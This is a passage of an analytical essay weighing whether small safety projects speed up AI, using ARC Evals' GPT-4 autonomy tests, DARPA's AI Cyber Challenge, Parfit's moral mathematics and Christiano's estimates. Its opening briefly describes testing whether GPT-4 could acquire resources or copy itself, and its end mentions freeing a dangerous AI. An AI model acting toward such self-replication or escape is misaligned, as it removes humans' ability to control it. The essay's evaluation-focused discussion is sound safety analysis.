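The second case concerns tests for dangerous abilities. Before GPT-4 was released, ARC Evals, a small team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that later became the separate organisation METR, tested whether an early version of the model could act on its own, for example by acquiring resources or copying itself. The team put GPT-4 in a loop in which it could reason in writing, run code, see the results and hand tasks to copies of itself. The model largely failed the test, which OpenAI described in the system card (a safety report) it published with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

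AutoGPT, released on 30 March, was a free program that also ran GPT-4 in a loop, giving it a goal and letting it choose its next steps. Within weeks it was among the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A participant in an online discussion about capabilities research suggested that AutoGPT's developers had read the system card, and that ARC Evals had therefore accidentally sped up AI a little. The same person thought the speedup was probably no more than a few weeks, because many others, such as the developers of LangChain, were doing similar things anyway.

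The participant gave no source for the claim about what the developers had read. The 16 days between the releases of the GPT-4 system card and AutoGPT are consistent with that claim, but equally consistent with other explanations. GPT-4 itself came out on the same day as the system card, and a program like AutoGPT becomes interesting once a model is good enough to run it.

The evidence about rivals is much stronger. LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, had been public since October 2022. In the same month, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, so neither could have copied a report from March 2023. OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web and run code, a week before AutoGPT came out. BabyAGI, another program that had GPT-4 write and work through its own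 task list, followed within days of AutoGPT. Its developer might have read the system card too, but ReAct and LangChain already show that the basic idea didn't depend on ARC Evals.

The system card could therefore plausibly have brought AutoGPT forward by a few weeks, but it probably brought distant AI milestones forward by much less. Suppose it brought programs like AutoGPT forward by three weeks, and that they made AI research 0.1% faster, which is generous given how often the early versions got stuck. Distant milestones would then arrive 30 minutes sooner.

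That calculation leaves out the attention AutoGPT attracted, which may have drawn developers and investors to agents. But BabyAGI attracted similar attention in the same weeks, and a report that GPT-4 had mostly failed as an agent was poor publicity for agents. Later agents became useful largely because the models improved. Of the three cases, this one fits the "drop in the bucket" argument best because specific rivals and their dates are known, not because ARC Evals was small.

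### The AI Cyber Challenge

The third case is closest to the hypothetical repair team. In 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA opened the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It offered $29.5 million in prizes over all rounds. If $50 billion in research spending buys a year of progress, that sum buys about five hours, although it excludes DARPA's own costs and whatever the teams spent beyond their winnings.

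Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. The teams' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize. Four of the seven teams released their systems as open source straight away, and the rest agreed to follow.

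The contest probably added little to general AI capability. The finalists didn't train new frontier models. Their systems mostly combined existing language models with older tools for testing software automatically, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had donated credits for using their models. So capability passed mainly from the frontier laboratories to the defenders. A laboratory could still learn from the published systems, or use the contest's tasks to train a general model to write and repair code, and the model would keep that skill when used for other work.

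In November 2024, nine months before the final of DARPA's contest, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a real flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program. Without the contest, companies with an interest in secure software would still have built such tools. They might have been slower to release them for free and to work on repairing flaws, which DARPA's scoring rewarded.

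General models then improved quickly. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the models it tested completed apprentice-level security tasks about half the time, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. It had also tested the first model that could complete some tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6, with standard tools and no specialised system built around it, had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software.

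A general model seems to have caught up with the contest's systems at finding flaws about six months after the final. This is a rough estimate, because the results aren't directly comparable. The 500 flaws are a company's claim about its own product, which searched without DARPA's time limits. The contest was about planted flaws and the 18 real ones were a side effect, so the two counts are a poor measure of the systems' relative skill. The institute's tasks test security skills in general, while DARPA required a repair that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. There is less evidence that general models caught up as quickly on repair.

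It may also be wrong to call systems of this kind "overtaken". They rely heavily on a language model, and anyone can replace the 2025 model in an open-source system with a newer one. The finalists' code for checking repairs and dividing up large programs may still be useful, or a better model may make it unnecessary. The contest score will certainly become outdated, because it applies only to a particular combination of system and model.

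The six months support the repair team's claim that a specialised tool adds little to what general models will soon do. They also limit how long the tool can protect anyone before a general model offers something similar, so the tool's benefit may be as replaceable as its harm.

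## Can many negligible contributions add up to a serious one?

Most of the effects estimated so far for a small project come to minutes or days. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that it is a mistake to treat such effects as nothing when they fall on very many people. His argument succeeds, but it doesn't rule out that a small harm can be outweighed or that somebody else would have done the same thing.

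### Drops of water

In one of Parfit's examples, adapted from Jonathan Glover, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. If unnoticed effects don't count, nobody has a reason to pour in a pint, and the men stay thirsty.

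The same reasoning excuses harm. If a thousand torturers each press a button that adds an unnoticeable amount of pain for each of the same thousand victims, the victims still end up in agony. Parfit answers that the large number of people affected roughly cancels out the small effect on each.

The repair team's $5 million equaled 53 minutes of AI progress by the spending method. If AI leads to a catastrophe that kills everyone, and it comes 53 minutes sooner, eight billion people together lose about 800,000 years of life. If the chance of that catastrophe is 10%, the expected loss is still 80,000 years.

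Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit's conclusion but called his three main arguments for it "highly questionable". Much of the difficulty is about pain, because it is odd to say that someone's pain is worse when they can't tell that it is. AI timing mostly avoids this problem, because a lost day of preparation is a loss whether or not anyone feels it.

In another version of Parfit's example, someone arrives when the cart is already full. Adding a pint would only make a pint run down the drain, so that person has no reason to pour. The repair team is in the same position if every frontier laboratory already has the team's training method. Only good evidence about rivals can show whether the team would make a small difference or none.

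Parfit accepted this kind of counterfactual reasoning and used it against what he called the share-of-the-total view. Suppose it takes four people standing on a platform to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. Five people are available, and one of them could save ten people elsewhere. By that view, if all five stay, each one's share is 20 miners, which seems better than saving ten. But the other four would save the miners anyway, so the fifth person should leave. Now suppose only four people are available, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. That person's share of the miners is only 25, but all 100 miners would die if that person left.

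The spending method is a share-of-the-total view, which gives a project credit in proportion to its budget. That is too much credit if others would have done the same work and too little if they couldn't have, so the method can't show that a particular project is harmless.

Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances. A nuclear engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk would soon cause a disaster, because a reactor has many components and runs for many days. Similarly, if one small team in a thousand finds an idea that speeds up progress by months or years, a funder who supports hundreds of such teams can't ignore that chance.

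### If every safety group gives the same excuse

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, "their marginal accelerations would quickly add up". This is true. A hundred projects the size of the repair team would bring AI forward by 3.7 days for each year they ran. But their benefits would add up too. If each project does more good than harm, and the projects don't affect one another, all hundred together also do more good than harm.

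The total effect can still be worse than the sum of the individual estimates if the benefits overlap and the harms don't. For example, ten teams might each publish a different training method that speeds up AI development, while building repair tools so similar that having all ten is little better than having one.

A more serious problem arises when the groups count one another as replacements. Suppose the repair team has found its method, and three other safety groups are working towards it. Each of the three has a 20% chance per year of finding and publishing it, and the frontier laboratories together have a 10% chance. As before, the method makes AI research 0.4% faster for as long as the world has it early.

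| Who holds the method back | Average wait for somebody else | Distant milestones come later by |
|---|---|---|
| Repair team only | 1.3 years | 1.9 days |
| All four safety groups | 9.5 years | 14 days |

If the repair team publishes, it can truthfully say it brought distant milestones forward by only 1.9 days, because another safety group would probably have published soon. The other three groups can say they did nothing. Yet if all four had held back, the milestones would have come 14 days later, so the groups' individual estimates leave out about 12 of those days.

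The team might also be able to persuade a replacement who shares its concerns, as Habryka thought possible with John Schulman in the case of RLHF.

### Which comparison should a single team use?

In 1984, Parfit considered two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but Parfit concluded that each acted wrongly because they killed the man together. He withdrew this explanation in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988). He now thought it was enough to ask what each person had reason to expect from their own act, and a gunman who doesn't know about the other expects to kill.

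When people do know about one another, the answer depends on what they would lose by holding back. If they would lose nothing, and there is any chance that the others will hold back too, each person should hold back, since it can't make things worse. If they would lose something, a person who holds back alone may lose it for very little benefit. A safety group that keeps a good method private gives up outside criticism and a result that might attract staff and donors. If it is sure that the others will publish, it gets only 1.9 days in return.

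Philosophers disagree about Parfit's original claim that people should consider sets of acts. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) defends a version of it and describes objections from Frank Jackson and Ben Eggleston. But the repair team doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it can talk to the other groups. Even in 1984, Parfit thought that someone who could persuade a group to do better ought to try.

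If the repair team thinks there is a 30% chance that the others will follow its example, the expected delay from holding back rises from 1.9 days to 5.5. A foundation that funds all four groups can count the full 14 days of delay, because it can make a publication policy a condition of all four grants.

When groups act separately, the risk of a mistake also adds up. Suppose that publishing the method does more harm than good, and each group has a 20% chance of misjudging this. If all four have the method and judge independently, there is a 59% chance that at least one publishes it. Conjecture argued, without giving numbers, that more of this work happens than is ideal because any group can go ahead alone.

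Conjecture also argued that money and prestige push researchers towards finding excuses for capabilities work. Rohin Shah replied that in the safety groups where he had worked, he had instead felt social pressure to avoid advancing capabilities. If the same is true of other groups, the 20% may be too high for work that colleagues can easily recognise as capabilities research, though it may still be about right for subtler by-products.

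Holding back together also has costs. A participant in a related discussion guessed that if the 20% of AI researchers most worried about alignment all left capabilities research, timelines would lengthen by only 5–10%, and those who remained would be the least likely to take warnings seriously. Keeping one training method private is a much smaller withdrawal, but the same concern applies to any policy that only careful groups follow.

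### Christiano's estimate for the whole field

Paul Christiano made the most explicit attempt to compare the field's by-products with its benefits. The 10% guess that reduced the repair team's 53 minutes to about five comes from this estimate, which he posted in 2023 in reply to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. It multiplies three quantities:

harm / benefit = A × B × C

A is safety researchers' share of all AI researchers (1–10%), B is how much they accelerate capabilities relative to direct capabilities work (10%), and C is the harm of losing a month relative to the benefit of a month's safety progress (10).

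In a month, then, the field makes one month of safety progress and brings AI forward by 44 minutes to seven hours. The harm from this acceleration is 1–10% as large as the benefit from the safety progress.

C is greater than 1 because a lost month takes time away from every other kind of preparation as well as from safety research. Setting C at 10 assumes that safety research is a tenth of all the useful preparation under way. Christiano thought C had been much lower in the past and would rise as more of the world responded to AI. By the same reasoning, C would be higher in 2026 than in 2023.

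The table shows how much the dispute over B matters. If B is 100%, the by-products do exactly as much harm as the safety work does good.

| Acceleration relative to direct capabilities work (B) | If safety researchers are 1% of the field | If they are 10% of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano said that by-products would be worth thinking about if B were 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 10. The bottom right figure is hard to believe for the field as a whole, because if a tenth of AI researchers were each ten times as good at advancing capabilities as the rest, they would produce more than half of all capabilities progress by accident. But B could easily be 10 for one unusual team.

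His own corrections went the other way, lowering the estimate to about 1%. The main one was for consistency. Because C compares safety research with all useful preparation, capabilities research should be compared with everything that brings advanced AI closer. He put the share of capabilities research at less than 30%, which reduces the range to at most 0.3–3%.

Avoiding dangerous topics would also lose much of the value of safety work if Christiano guessed correctly that giving up 30% of possible topics does two to four times as much damage as losing 30% of the output. The upper figure can't be taken literally, since it implies a loss of 120%, but even the lower one implies a loss of 60%. That loss would be worth accepting only if the by-products did more than 60% as much harm as the safety work did good. Three of the six combinations in the table meet that condition, and none of them uses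 Christiano's own value of B.

This is a good argument against abandoning whole topics, but a weaker one against checking individual results. If a few ideas produce most of the acceleration, safety groups could prevent much of it by keeping those ideas private, while giving up far less than 30% of their research.

Christiano suspected that many people object to these figures because they think the safety work is useless. If it is useless, it would be a waste even if it had no by-products. The estimate also doesn't cover people who deliberately advance capabilities because they think it will help with alignment, and Conjecture said those people were its main concern.

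### Work that can't be hurried

Some safety research can be split among many people, but other parts have to happen in sequence because each idea depends on somebody having understood the one before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the years available for this sequential work "serial time". He thinks people who compare safety progress with capabilities progress usually overlook this scarcer resource.

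In his simplified example, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People working in parallel can do 900 of these in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four parts that each take 25 years, however many researchers join. If advanced AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the easily divided work.

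Soares thinks that research on the behaviour of existing models tends to be easy to divide, while developing the right concepts for understanding minds is slow. He compares the slow work to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without years of concentrated thought. On this view, C in Christiano's formula is very large, because no amount of divisible research can replace the lost time.

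The example has a sharp deadline, so a small acceleration matters only when the margin is thin. If advanced AI were 40 years away, the slow work would still finish in time after losing two years. If it were ten years away, the slow work would miss the deadline even without that loss. Real teams don't know the margin. Suppose the slow work is equally likely to finish at any time from ten years before advanced AI arrives to ten years after. Each year of acceleration then adds five percentage points to the chance of missing the deadline. With a one-year lead time, the repair team's method speeds up AI by 1.5 days, which adds about 1 in 5,000 to that chance. Parfit said people shouldn't ignore chances this small when the stakes are this high.

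Christiano disputed Soares's claim that safety progress is mainly sequential and capabilities progress isn't, and said Soares hadn't offered real evidence for it. Others noticed that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering often speeds up when more people work on it, as in wartime. A defender replied that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle.

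Another objection is that researchers can't do much of the slow work early. One commenter argued that how to align an AI system depends on its design and how it will learn, which only capabilities research can reveal. If so, a year just before advanced AI is worth much more than a year long before it. Christiano similarly thought most current safety work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the danger. If later years are twice as valuable, and the overhang correction gives back half of any early acceleration, then the half-year regained later makes up for the year lost now.

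Capabilities research may also have slow parts. If one of those is holding up progress, a by-product that does some of the work that can be split among many people earlier won't bring advanced AI much closer. Soares thought mainstream research was more likely to bring AI forward, but only by a little, because others would have the same idea months or years later. He thought unusual research was less likely to have any effect but could have a much larger one.

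### The benefits are replaceable too

Developers who discount their project's harm because others would have done the same must discount its benefits in the same way. In another of Parfit's examples, someone can save either one person's life or another person's arm, but knows that somebody else will save the life if they don't. They should save the arm, but they would wrongly choose the life if they counted saving it as their own achievement.

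So the repair team can take credit only for the attacks its tool stops that nobody else's tool would have stopped. If general models catch up with the tool after about six months, as they seem to have done with the AI Cyber Challenge's systems, the tool's benefit is about six months of protection.

Let V be the value of a year of this protection and D the value of delaying AI as a whole by a year. If another group would have published the training method a year later, the method brings distant milestones forward by about 1.5 days. The project as a whole does more good than harm if

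0.5 × V > (1.5 / 365) × D

which means that V must be more than about 0.8% of D. The condition changes a great deal with the lead times:

| Situation | Lead time of the tool | Acceleration from the method | Smallest V that justifies the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others publish the method after a year | 6 months | 1.5 days | 0.8% of D |
| A company is three weeks from selling an equally good tool | 3 weeks | 1.5 days | 7% of D |
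| All four safety groups could have agreed to hold the method back | 6 months | 14 days | 8% of D |
| The team releases the tool but keeps the method private | 6 months | about none | almost nothing |

The option in the last row is the easiest improvement available to the team. The benefit comes from the tool and nearly all of the harm comes from publishing the method, so the tool's benefit doesn't justify publishing the method. The team would need a separate reason to publish it, such as a safety use for the method itself.

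The collective problem also applies to benefits. If four defensive teams each decide that the others will build the tool, none of them builds it. A participant in the discussion of serial time observed that almost any one person's expected effect on anything important, including solutions to alignment, is close to zero. Somebody who rounds the harm down to zero has to do the same to the benefit, and then has no reason to start the project.

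### How much is a year of delay worth?

The comparison depends on D, which few people have tried to estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) noted that researchers had put a lot of effort into predicting when advanced AI will arrive, but apparently much less into studying how the date affects the risk. Several people have offered figures since then, but most are rough guesses in online discussions.

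One of these puts a dollar value on a day of delay. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that an extra $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, or roughly 50 cents per day of life. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill ten billion people, delaying AI by one day saves a billion expected days of life, worth about $500 million. At that rate, the repair team's 1.5 days would do about $750 million of harm. Even the 53 minutes from the spending method would do $18 million of harm, more than three times the team's budget.

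This calculation assumes that delay only postpones the catastrophe. If the extra time also makes the catastrophe less likely, a day's delay does more good. But the calculation leaves out the other 90% of cases, in which AI might prevent many deaths. More than 150,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would soon prevent most of those deaths, a day's delay could lead to over 100,000 more deaths in expectation, against the equivalent of 50,000 lives gained, and D would change sign.

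Nick Bostrom makes this kind of argument in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, which asks when building AI far more capable than people would be best for those alive now. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom points out that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. In the discussion of the paper, one participant defended its focus on living people by observing that political debate is almost entirely about them. Another thought this standpoint was about as useful as a sociopath's.

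The opposite position gives great weight to future generations. *The standard case for delaying AI* sets out the reasoning to challenge it. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while faster progress only brings a good future forward slightly. So even a tiny reduction in risk is worth a long delay, and slowing AI down is one way to achieve that reduction. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, for a standard utilitarian, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

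*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* shows how much depends on this choice. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Suppose that the risk from deploying it falls by 10% each year as people prepare, while other dangers have a 0.1% chance per year of wiping out humanity. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it adds. With m as the yearly background risk and k as the rate at which the deployment risk falls, the best time to stop waiting is when the deployment risk reaches

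m / (m + k)

which is about 1% here. If the risk is 10% today, it takes 22 years to fall that far. The model's explanation adds that people who care more about their own survival should use a higher background risk and will accept more danger. For someone with a 1% chance of dying each year, the threshold is about 9%, and the wait shrinks to just over a year.

People in online discussions have also stated how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. One participant's overall figure was 0.1 percentage points. Another called this very aggressive from society's point of view and guessed that the public would endorse something closer to 0.01. Someone who counts only living people, and expects AI to end most deaths, would want roughly one percentage point, since about 1% of people die each year. The utilitarian argument of 2003 implies a ten-millionth of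 a percentage point, so the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of ten million.

The practical disagreement may be smaller than that. The participant who gave 0.1 thought that delaying wildly superhuman AI by about ten years probably made sense even at one percentage point per year, because they expected the extra time to reduce the risk so much. Another person valued each doubling of the period between understanding how to build advanced AI and reaching superintelligence at 0.5–1% of the future, but someone replied that extending this period would do harm.

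*Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* uses an economic model to estimate how much to spend on reducing the risk. Averaged over many simulations, the best amount is more than 8% of gross domestic product, even without any concern for future generations. In some cases the best amount is zero, mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The model estimates the value of lower risk, not of extra time, so it gives no figure for D.

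We can use the deployment model to complete the repair team's comparison. If the risk today is 10%, a year's delay raises humanity's chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points. The tool's protection has to be worth at least 0.8% of that, equivalent to preventing a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction each year. For people with a 1% yearly chance of dying, the gain from delay is about ten times smaller, so the requirement falls to 1 in 140,000. Across eight billion people, these chances amount to about 570,000 and 57,000 lives a year.

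A tool that only keeps hospitals and power grids running is unlikely to save that many lives. The team's tool could save enough if attackers might otherwise use software flaws to cause a global catastrophe, or to steal or free a dangerous AI system. Anyone who accepts these assumptions should therefore want the team to release the tool but withhold the training method.
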